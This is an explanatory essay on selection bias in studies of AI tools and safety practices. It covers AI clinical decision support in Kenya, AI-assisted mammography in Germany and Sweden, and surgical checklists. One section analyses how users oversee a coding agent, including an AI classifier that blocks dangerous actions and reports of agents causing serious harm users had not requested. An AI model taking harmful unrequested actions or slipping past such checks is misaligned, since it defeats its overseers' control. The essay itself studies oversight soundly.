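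Some of the difference between the two periods may also be due to chance. Korom and colleagues describe the later effect as significantly greater, but a rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two periods as independent, gives weaker evidence. The improvement is only just statistically significant for history-taking, slightly short of significance for treatment, and well short of it for diagnosis. For the choice of tests, the estimated benefit was a little smaller in the later period.

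The Penda study compared clinicians who had both the AI tool and coaching with clinicians who had neither. Learning to write notes during the visit and knowing that managers were watching might have improved some clinicians' work without any AI. Penda could have measured the effect of coaching separately by giving everyone in the AI group the repaired software and coaching a random half of them.

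The improvement also came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the difference was greatest when the model had checked the notes many times. A clinic that cannot spare the extra minutes may benefit less from the same alerts.

### A trial with no added incentives

The second study began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first had ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of nearly the same tool in all 16 clinics, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use AI Consult, because they wanted to know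 how it performed in routine care.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

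The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one. When failures are this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of rates, so 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures with the tool. The interval runs from 45% fewer to 8% more, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and found a clearer difference. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

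The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4%, which suggests there was room for coaching to help.

Coaching people to obey alerts is risky when the alerts are wrong. An earlier review of the click-to-use version, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 responses. Clinicians adopted 67 of them at least partly, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. The "left in red" rate counts every rejected red alert against the clinician, even when the clinician was right to reject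 it. A programme that rewards a low rate should therefore also check whether the advice was good.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted estimate was lower. This can happen when the two groups of patients attend different clinics. For example, a tool could cut failures by a quarter in each of two clinics and still have a higher raw failure rate, if most of the patients whose clinicians have it attend the clinic where failures are more common.

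| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk clinic | 84 of 2,800 (3%) | 48 of 1,200 (4%) |
| Lower-risk clinic | 9 of 1,200 (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 (1%) |
| Both | 93 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because the groups have different mixes of patients. Comparing patients within each clinic shows the true reduction of one quarter.

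Penda's trial had a similar imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the group with the tool and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Randomly assigning the 103 clinicians did not prevent this, because they work at particular clinics and see different numbers of patients. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw comparison would make the tool look less effective than it was.

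The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The adjusted figure is probably more reliable, although it too is compatible with no effect.

### Fewer errors, but no clear change in patients' health

The first study's headline result is about errors in records and the second's is about patients' health, so together they don't show that AI Consult works with coaching and fails without it. Where the two studies measured similar things, their results were similar. In both, reviewers preferred the records of clinicians with the tool, and there was no statistically significant difference in how patients fared. When called about a week later in the first study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said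 they were not feeling better. Chance could explain that difference, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

The second trial also did not cleanly test the tool without support. Penda already had regular audits, peer review and performance feedback. Clinicians had spent the previous weeks in the first study, and the second trial randomly assigned them to groups again, so some in the group without the tool had probably already used it and received coaching. If they kept the habits they had learned, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

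Most primary care patients recover regardless of what the clinician writes down, so even a real improvement in decisions may prevent few bad outcomes. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a modest reduction. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

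Reviews of records may also exaggerate the improvement. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a reviewer who never meets the patient can mistake a fuller note for better care. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the visits, but 19% and 22% when two OpenAI models did. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate well.

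The trial's data on actual prescriptions are less favorable than the panel's ratings. Among patients with a fever, there was no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

### Whether other clinics would gain less or more

Clinics with less support than Penda may see smaller benefits. A typical clinic may have no electronic records, no programmers to fix a slow system and nobody to study thousands of alerts a day. Korom and colleagues call Penda "a particularly strong setting" for digital health tools and say other settings need their own tests.

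Agweyu and colleagues give a reason to expect larger benefits. Penda's standard of care was already fairly high, which probably left the tool less to improve (a ceiling effect), so they think it might help more in clinics with fewer resources. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parts of the same product:

errors prevented = errors made × share the tool flags × share of flagged errors that staff correct

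Suppose staff at a well-supported clinic make 30 errors per 100 visits, the tool flags half of them, and staff correct 60% of those flagged. The tool then prevents 9 errors per 100 visits. If a weaker clinic has 50 errors per 100 visits and the tool also flags half of them, it would prevent 12.5 if staff corrected half of the flagged errors, but only 7.5 if they corrected 30%. The weaker clinic gains more if its staff correct more than 36% of the flagged errors.

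The tool may also flag a smaller share in a weaker clinic, since a language model can only check what the clinician has recorded. Even at Penda, staff reviewing safety reports found cases where AI Consult could not have helped because the notes lacked the necessary detail.

### Tests outside Penda

As of early December 2026, no trial of AI Consult at another organisation appears to have been published. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, which used a different tool at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

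The health workers liked the tool and said it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones, a fall of only 0.9 percentage points that chance could explain. With the model's advice, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three.

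Academic physicians who saw only the records of 59 selected patients judged that the advice reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met those patients saw a fall of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The academics had more training and may have noticed risks that the others missed. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about the error reductions at Penda, where reviewers also relied on records.

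The health workers in Kano followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Coaching them to follow more of the recommendations might have achieved little, since almost half would not have brought the plans closer.

The Nigerian result counts against the idea that a tool must help more wherever care is worse. It is not a failed replication of Penda's results, because the software and staff were different and the health workers knew that their plans would not affect the patient's treatment. The Nigerian clinics also had their own electronic records and more staff than typical public clinics, so the study provides little evidence about places without such resources.

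Other trials may fill that gap. *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025), from the global health non-profit PATH, describes a telephone service that lets health workers get answers from a language model without a computer, smartphone or internet connection. PATH also sponsored the second Penda trial.

### An effect for each level of support

The population effect, the average change if every team had the tool, treats "having the tool" as a single condition. But a team could have it with weekly coaching or with only a login. Y₁, the incident rate with the tool, can differ between the two. The population effect therefore has no single value until someone specifies the support, and the formula needs a label s for it:

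population effect with support s = E[Y₁(s) − Y₀]

Suppose the vendor in the invented case coached all 100 volunteer teams, and this coaching made the tool more effective. The tool prevented 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks in these teams, but would have prevented only 0.8 without coaching. In the other 900 teams, it would prevent 2.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks with coaching and 1 without.

| What the 1,000 teams receive | Average change in incidents per 1,000 tasks |
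|---|---|
| Tool and coaching for all | −2.45 |
| Tool for all, coaching only for the 100 volunteers | −1.10 |
| Tool for all, no coaching | −0.98 |

All three figures are correct answers to what the tool would do for the whole population. Even a perfect trial among the volunteers would not reveal the second or third figure if every team in it had coaching. Adjusting for differences between the teams would not reveal them either, because the missing information is about a condition under which nobody used the tool.

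The choice also affects the cost. If one trainer can support 20 teams, the vendor needs 5 trainers for the volunteers and 50 for everyone. Buyers should not expect the result in the first row of the table from the software alone, so those who want it have to include the trainers' salaries in the price.

Coaching may also lower Y₀, the incident rate without the tool. If it does, comparing coached users with uncoached non-users attributes some of the effect of coaching to the tool. A study could measure what the tool adds to coaching by coaching both groups, or the tool's effect alone by coaching neither.

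Through Horizon 1000, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda. They have promised "funding, technology, and technical support", according to Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI team up to pilot AI solutions*. Good results would show how the tools perform in clinics that receive this help. A health ministry extending the tools to other clinics would have to pay for similar help or plan for a different effect.

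## Staff who choose case by case when to use the tool

Selection continues after a team installs a tool, because staff can often decide which cases to use it on. An engineer might leave a monitor running for routine jobs and switch it off for urgent ones because it slows the agent down. If urgent jobs go wrong more often, the log will show a lower incident rate for monitored jobs than for unmonitored ones, even if the monitor has no effect.

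Comparing teams cannot correct this error, because the same engineer handles both kinds of task. The analyst needs to know how risky each case looked, who handled it and whether the tool was on. A study of breast cancer screening in Germany recorded all three.

### An optional AI viewer in German breast screening

The German programme screens women aged 50 to 69. Two radiologists independently read each woman's X-ray images, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests.

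*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The sites had an image viewer from the German company Vara with two AI features. The first is a "normal" tag on examinations that the AI model classifies as highly unsuspicious, about 57% of all examinations. Radiologists see the tag in their worklist before they open the images. The second feature, the safety net, operates only after a radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious. If the model classifies them as highly suspicious, an alert marks the region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

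For each examination, the 119 radiologists could use either the AI viewer or their usual one, which had no AI. Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report from the AI viewer, and in the control group if neither did. The AI group had 260,739 examinations and the control group had 201,079. In more than half of the AI group, only one reader had used the AI viewer, so the study measures a mixture of partial and full use.

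In the control group, the safety net ran in shadow mode, as AI Consult did at Penda Health. This let the researchers later compare the model's ratings of how suspicious the examinations in each group were.

### Easy examinations went to the AI viewer

Feedback sessions during the study showed that some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They used the AI viewer for normal examinations because it listed them separately, so they could read them quickly one after another. They used their usual software for suspicious images because its zoom enlarged all four views at once, a feature the AI viewer lacked at first. Another reason was that annotations didn't transfer well between viewers, which made consensus conferences awkward if colleagues had used different ones.

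These habits had little to do with whether AI finds cancer, but they distorted the comparison because examinations tagged normal contain very few cancers. Radiologists used AI for 59% of the examinations tagged normal and 53% of the others. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that a smaller gap, 61.7% versus 66.8%, would create a false 13.6% difference in detection rates even if AI had no effect.

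The published counts show the distortion.

| Examinations | Cancers found per 1,000 with AI | Cancers found per 1,000 without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 0.13 (20 of 154,891) | 0.23 (25 of 107,164) |
| Not tagged normal | 15.7 (1,659 of 105,848) | 12.5 (1,177 of 93,915) |
| All | 6.4 (1,679 of 260,739) | 6.0 (1,202 of 201,079) |

Among examinations not tagged normal, the detection rate was 25% higher with AI, although the bottom row suggests that AI raised detection by about 8%. If both groups had the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations as the whole study, the rates would be about 6.9 per 1,000 with AI and 5.6 without it, a difference of 23%.

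In the top row, radiologists using AI found fewer cancers than the control group's rate would predict (20 instead of about 36). They may have looked less carefully at images that already had a reassuring tag, or moved odd-looking ones to their usual viewer. With so few cancers, the difference could also be due to chance.

The groups also differed in who read the examinations. Clinics recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group, although the AI group had the larger share of normal examinations. The most likely reason is that the radiologists who used AI the most tended to recall more women even without it. Recalling more women can uncover more cancers, so the figure of 23% may partly reflect these radiologists' habits.

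### Weighting by the chance of using AI

To allow for both differences, Eisemann and colleagues used propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that a case gets the treatment, given what the analyst knows about it:

e = P(A=1 | readers, tag)

Here A=1 means an examination was in the AI group. The researchers estimated e for each examination from which set of radiologists read it and whether it was tagged normal.

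They then applied overlap weighting, which weights each examination by the probability that it would have been in the other group. An examination read with AI gets a weight of 1 − e, and one read without AI gets a weight of e. An examination that went to the AI viewer therefore counts heavily if it was unlikely to go there, and very little if it was almost certain to.

Suppose the same two radiologists read 10,000 examinations tagged normal and 10,000 others. They use AI for 80% of those tagged normal and 40% of the others. The examinations tagged normal contain no cancers. In the others, the radiologists find 10 cancers per 1,000 examinations without AI and 12 with it, so AI truly raises detection by 20%.

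| Examinations | Read with AI | Read without AI | e | Weighted number with AI | Weighted number without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 8,000 × 0.2 = 1,600 | 2,000 × 0.8 = 1,600 |
| Others | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0.4 | 4,000 × 0.6 = 2,400 | 6,000 × 0.4 = 2,400 |

Before weighting, the radiologists find 48 cancers in 12,000 examinations with AI (4 per 1,000) and 60 in 8,000 without it (7.5 per 1,000), so AI appears to cut detection almost in half. Weighting gives both groups the same mix of examinations. The rates become 28.8 in 4,000 with AI (7.2 per 1,000) and 24 in 4,000 without it (6 per 1,000), so the weighted comparison gives the correct result, a 20% increase in detection with AI.

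In PRAIM, the weighted detection rates were 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Weighting also removed the excess in recalls, giving rates of 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The estimated increase in detection stayed at 17.6% when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density, screening round and supervision by a third radiologist. It was 19.0% when they adjusted for individual radiologists instead of sets.

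### Which examinations the weighted answer describes

Overlap weighting gives the most influence to examinations in which the radiologist was about as likely to use AI as not. A set of 100 examinations counts as 25 in each group if the probability of AI use, e, is 0.5, as 9 if e is 0.9, and as about 1 if e is 0.99. Radiologists who almost always or almost never used AI therefore have little effect on the result.

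The more familiar method, inverse propensity weighting, estimates the average effect across all examinations. It gives an examination read without AI a weight of 1/(1 − e), where e is the estimated probability that the examination would be read with AI. If e is 0.99, that examination counts as 100, and a single chance cancer can change the overall result. Eisemann and colleagues chose overlap weighting because some sets of radiologists had extreme scores. Inverse weighting gave similar results after they removed the most extreme cases.

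The 17.6% figure mainly describes radiologists who moved between the two viewers. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a clinic required AI for every examination, because radiologists who avoid the AI viewer might ignore its alerts. All 12 sites had already acquired the system, although one contributed no examinations to the AI group. Weighting within these sites does not make the results represent sites that declined the system. That would require weighting the volunteer sites to match the wider population.

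The method also assumes that, among examinations with the same tag read by the same radiologists, the choice of viewer was unrelated to whether the woman had cancer. This assumption could fail because the tag is crude. An examination without a normal tag might look slightly unusual, or it might look alarming. A radiologist could open the images, see a lump and switch viewers before submitting the report.

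Among examinations not tagged normal, the model rated 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. The AI group may therefore have contained slightly more cancers, which would exaggerate the tool's benefit. But this comparison doesn't adjust for differences between radiologists and sites, which might explain the gap.

### How much bias the placebo check allows

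In a placebo check, an analyst looks for an effect where none can exist, as in the comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people before the flu season. Eisemann and colleagues repeated their analysis with a placebo intervention in place of the real use of AI. If the weighting worked, the apparent effect should have disappeared.

The average difference was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. The researchers concluded that no bias remained, but the interval is too wide to support that. The estimated increase of 17.6% would fall to roughly 5% if the bias were 11.6%, and rise to about 31% if it were −9.9%. The check makes it unlikely that bias alone produced the estimated increase, but bias and chance together still could have.

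A placebo check can also miss bias from reasons nobody recorded. If analysts assign the placebo based on the radiologists and the tag, the placebo will not reproduce a radiologist's habit of switching viewers after glimpsing a lump.

The choice of method matters more here because the researchers changed their plan during the study, after learning how radiologists were using the viewers. They tested several methods on simulated data and kept the only one that was both unbiased and precise enough. Vara funded PRAIM and helped design the study, interpret the data and write the report. Three authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five others were Vara customers who had taken part as radiologists. Researchers at the University of Lübeck ran the statistical analysis, and the anonymised data and code are public, so others can test whether different choices would have changed the result.

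### From alert to diagnosis

A second way to judge the AI's contribution is to follow each safety-net alert to its result, which requires no comparison between the groups.

| Step in the AI group | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rating triggered the safety net | 3,959 | 1.5% of examinations |
| Radiologist saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48% |
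| Clinic recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Tests confirmed cancer | 204 | 38% |

Many alerts never appeared because the radiologist had already judged the images suspicious. Of the recalls that followed an alert the radiologist accepted, 38% led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the weighted difference of 1.0. This supports the weighted result, because the count does not depend on who chose which viewer. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is certain only if the second radiologist also judged the images unsuspicious, since one suspicious reading is enough to send a case to a consensus conference.

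Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts they saw. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, so the data cannot show whether the radiologists were right to reject the alerts. The researchers plan to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up.

### A randomised trial with a different workflow

In Sweden's MASAI trial, a computer randomly assigned each examination to reading with or without AI after the radiographer had taken the images, so staff did not choose when to use the tool (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group they would read. Of 106,106 women, 172 (0.2%) declined to take part.

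The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 (about 7%) went to two radiologists and almost all the others went to only one, which cut the number of readings by 44%. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher.

| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of AI or no AI | Radiologists | Chance |
| Number of readers with AI | Two | One for most examinations |
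| Information before the first look | Normal tag | Risk score |
| Women's ages | 50–69 | 40–80 |
| Recall rate without AI | 3.8% (weighted) | 1.9% |
| Increase in cancers found | 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) | 29% (9% to 51%) |

The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This just met the trial's preset standard that AI-supported reading be no more than 20% worse, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

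Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity can improve without an equal benefit to patients. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but, judging by the rates, led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The same question remains open in PRAIM, where about 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive.

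MASAI, a trial in which radiologists couldn't choose when to use AI, also found more cancers, which makes it more plausible that PRAIM's benefit is real. But it can't confirm PRAIM's estimate of a 17.6% increase in detection. MASAI's interval is so wide that it would also have been consistent with an increase of 10% or 45% in PRAIM. The two studies also tested different software, used in different ways, so their true effects need not be equal. They would look just as consistent if AI had raised detection by 8% in Germany and bias accounted for the rest of PRAIM's estimate.

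Other studies show how much the effect can vary. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports an increase of 4% in a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI, and 13.8% in a Korean study in which AI supported a single radiologist. The review averages these two results with MASAI's but advises against using the average, because the studies addressed different questions. A direct test for self-selection in PRAIM would randomly assign examinations at the same German sites, with the same software.

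### How users supervise a coding agent

Users of AI agents also decide case by case how much to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, it asked users to approve each action by default, and they could also interrupt it while it was working.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
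|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between the user's instruction and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the figures as users changing strategy: instead of approving every step, they watch the agent and step in when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who rejects a bad action at the approval prompt has less need to interrupt.

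However, the difference may arise partly because the new and experienced users are different people. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Suppose 10% of new users are enthusiasts who approve everything automatically in 40% of their sessions, the rest do so in 18%, and nobody changes their habits. The average would be about 20% among new users, but 40% at 750 sessions if only the enthusiasts got that far. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would separate this effect from growing trust.

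More interruptions do not necessarily mean safer work. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. In a sample of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. The study doesn't count the harmful actions that users failed to stop, so it cannot show what share they caught.

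Its data on other agents built with Anthropic's models suggest that people oversee agents less on complex tasks, where oversight may be harder. People appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

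### Comparing modes that users chose

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares manual approval with auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

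Users chose their own modes, so the tasks may have differed between modes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who follow this advice will approve their most dangerous work by hand, which would make manual approval look worse even if both methods were equally good. The easier cases may have gone to the AI, as in PRAIM.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes appear to differ in safety. Suppose 63 of 10,000 sessions in each mode contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Starting from a random sample of all sessions would make the comparison sounder.

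Anthropic's separate experiment avoids both problems. In each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they stopped.

Because the researchers planted the commands, they knew how many there were to catch, and nobody could withhold difficult cases from either method the way developers withheld tasks from METR's trial. In ordinary use, users approve 97% of prompts, which could mean that nearly all the actions are safe or that people click without reading. The test suggests that many people click without reading, though testers with none of their own code at risk may have been less careful than real users.

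On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Until then, many people approved actions by hand only because they had never changed the settings. People who still approve actions by hand under the new default are more likely to have chosen to, perhaps because their work is risky. A comparison of the two modes made after the change could therefore show a different gap in harm, even if both modes worked as before.

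## What happened when safety practices spread from volunteers to everyone

When a government or company requires a practice that volunteers have tried, the requirement also covers organisations that would have declined. Researchers can treat it as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes who gets a treatment. If the practice then helps less than it did among the volunteers, the volunteers may have been unusual, but many other things may also have changed. A surgical checklist and a programme to prevent infections in intensive care are two well-studied cases from hospitals.

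### A checklist for surgery

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched a 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. The team goes through it before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed.

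*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009), by Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, reports a pilot in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared patients before and after the change and had no control group. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

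Ontario came close to making the checklist compulsory when its health ministry required hospitals, from July 2010, to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 hospitals, all of which had adopted a checklist by September 2010. For each hospital, it compared a three-month period ending three months before adoption with one starting three months after. The two periods covered more than 200,000 operations.

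Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), which is consistent with anything from 20% fewer deaths to 3% more, but not with the pilot's fall of almost half.

### Objections to the Ontario study

In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), David Urbach and Justin Dimick debated the evidence with Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, two leaders of the pilot. Haynes and Gawande objected that most of the Ontario operations were outpatient procedures, such as eye surgery, in which few patients die. That mix affects the absolute reduction in deaths, but it does not explain why the relative reduction was small. The death rate fell by about 8% among inpatients (from 1.71% to 1.58%) and about 9% among emergency patients (from 4.51% to 4.12%),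 much the same as in the whole study.

Haynes and Gawande also criticised the short follow-up. Urbach and colleagues had tried longer and shorter periods and found similar results, but the benefit of a habit that takes years to form could still appear later.

The most common objection was about compliance. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial by Lucian Leape, who thought that staff had probably ticked the boxes without carrying out the steps. Hospitals in Alberta, another Canadian province, also reported nearly 100% use, but observers found that staff had completed the checklist properly in only 41% of operations, according to Healthy Debate's *Safe surgery checklists*.

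Compliance that poor would only just reconcile Ontario's results with the pilot's. If Ontario's staff also used the checklist properly in 41% of operations, and proper use cut deaths by 46% (the pilot's figure before rounding), deaths overall would fall by about 19%, which is at the edge of Ontario's confidence interval. The fall would be even smaller if staff skipped the checklist in the most dangerous operations. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a reply to critics by Urbach's team, describes this as the usual pattern.

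Results from a Dutch hospital show how misleading that pattern can be. After the hospital made the checklist mandatory, the odds of death were 77% lower than before among patients whose checklist staff had fully completed, and 57% higher among patients with no checklist. Staff probably skipped the form when a patient needed surgery at once, so the completed checklists belonged to safer cases, just as the men who took their placebo reliably in the Coronary Drug Project were healthier to begin with. Skipping the form is unlikely to have caused the deaths itself.

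The pilot may also have overstated the benefit for its own eight hospitals. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. Urbach's team points out that many items on the checklist were already standard practice, and that earlier research had judged far fewer than half of surgical deaths to be preventable even with perfect care. Staff may also work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, regardless of the checklist. The one published randomised trial that Urbach and Dimick could cite in 2019 covered two hospitals and found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths.

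The Ontario data also allowed a more direct test of whether volunteers do better. Some hospitals adopted a checklist as early as June 2008, while 37 of the 101 began in April 2010, shortly before public reporting. Urbach and colleagues assumed that the earlier adopters were more enthusiastic, but found no substantial difference in the checklist's effect between earlier and later adopters. The test could have detected only a large difference, because deaths fell by just about 60 across all 101 hospitals.

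### Scotland and South Carolina

Scotland also required the checklist everywhere, but gave hospitals more help. Between 2008 and 2010, a national safety programme trained staff, held meetings twice a year to share methods, and displayed each operating theatre's record of checklist use on its walls. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) analysed 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation from 2000 to 2014. It used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a change and tests whether later figures depart from it.

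South Carolina's voluntary programme invited every hospital in the state to complete twelve steps, with coaching and team training. The 14 hospitals that finished by December 2013 did about 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, according to *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths* (Becker's ASC). *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), also led by Haynes, compared the change in deaths at these hospitals with the change at the other 44.

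| Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight in the pilot | 1.5% | 0.8% | The same hospitals earlier |
| 101 in Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | The same hospitals earlier |
| All acute hospitals in Scotland | 0.76% (2000) | 0.46% (2014) | The earlier trend |
| 14 in South Carolina that finished the programme | 3.38% (2010) | 2.84% (2013) | The other 44 |
| The other 44 in South Carolina | 3.50% (2010) | 3.71% (2013) | |

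The studies counted different operations and deaths, so only the changes within each row are comparable. In Scotland, mortality barely changed before 2008. It then fell by 0.069 percentage points a year during the roll-out and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate in 2014 would have been 0.72%. The actual rate was about 36% lower.

The Scottish figures include every acute hospital, so the result cannot be due to choosing hospitals that were good at finishing programmes. Mortality did not improve among patients who had no operation, which makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation. However, the study cannot separate the effect of the checklist from that of the training and feedback that came with it, or from other changes in surgery during those years. Ramsay and colleagues did not measure how well staff used the checklist,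 and they acknowledge that they cannot establish cause. Several of them also had a stake in the result. Gawande, for example, had advised the Scottish programme (Medical Xpress, 2019).

The results from Scotland and Ontario differ less than the table suggests. The midpoints of Ontario's two study periods were nine months apart. At the rate mortality fell during Scotland's roll-out, it would drop by 0.05 percentage points in nine months, and in Ontario it dropped by 0.06. The comparison is rough, because Ontario's periods centred on each hospital's own adoption date while Scotland's figure is a national average. Still, Ontario's small drop over nine months does not rule out a large one over several years.

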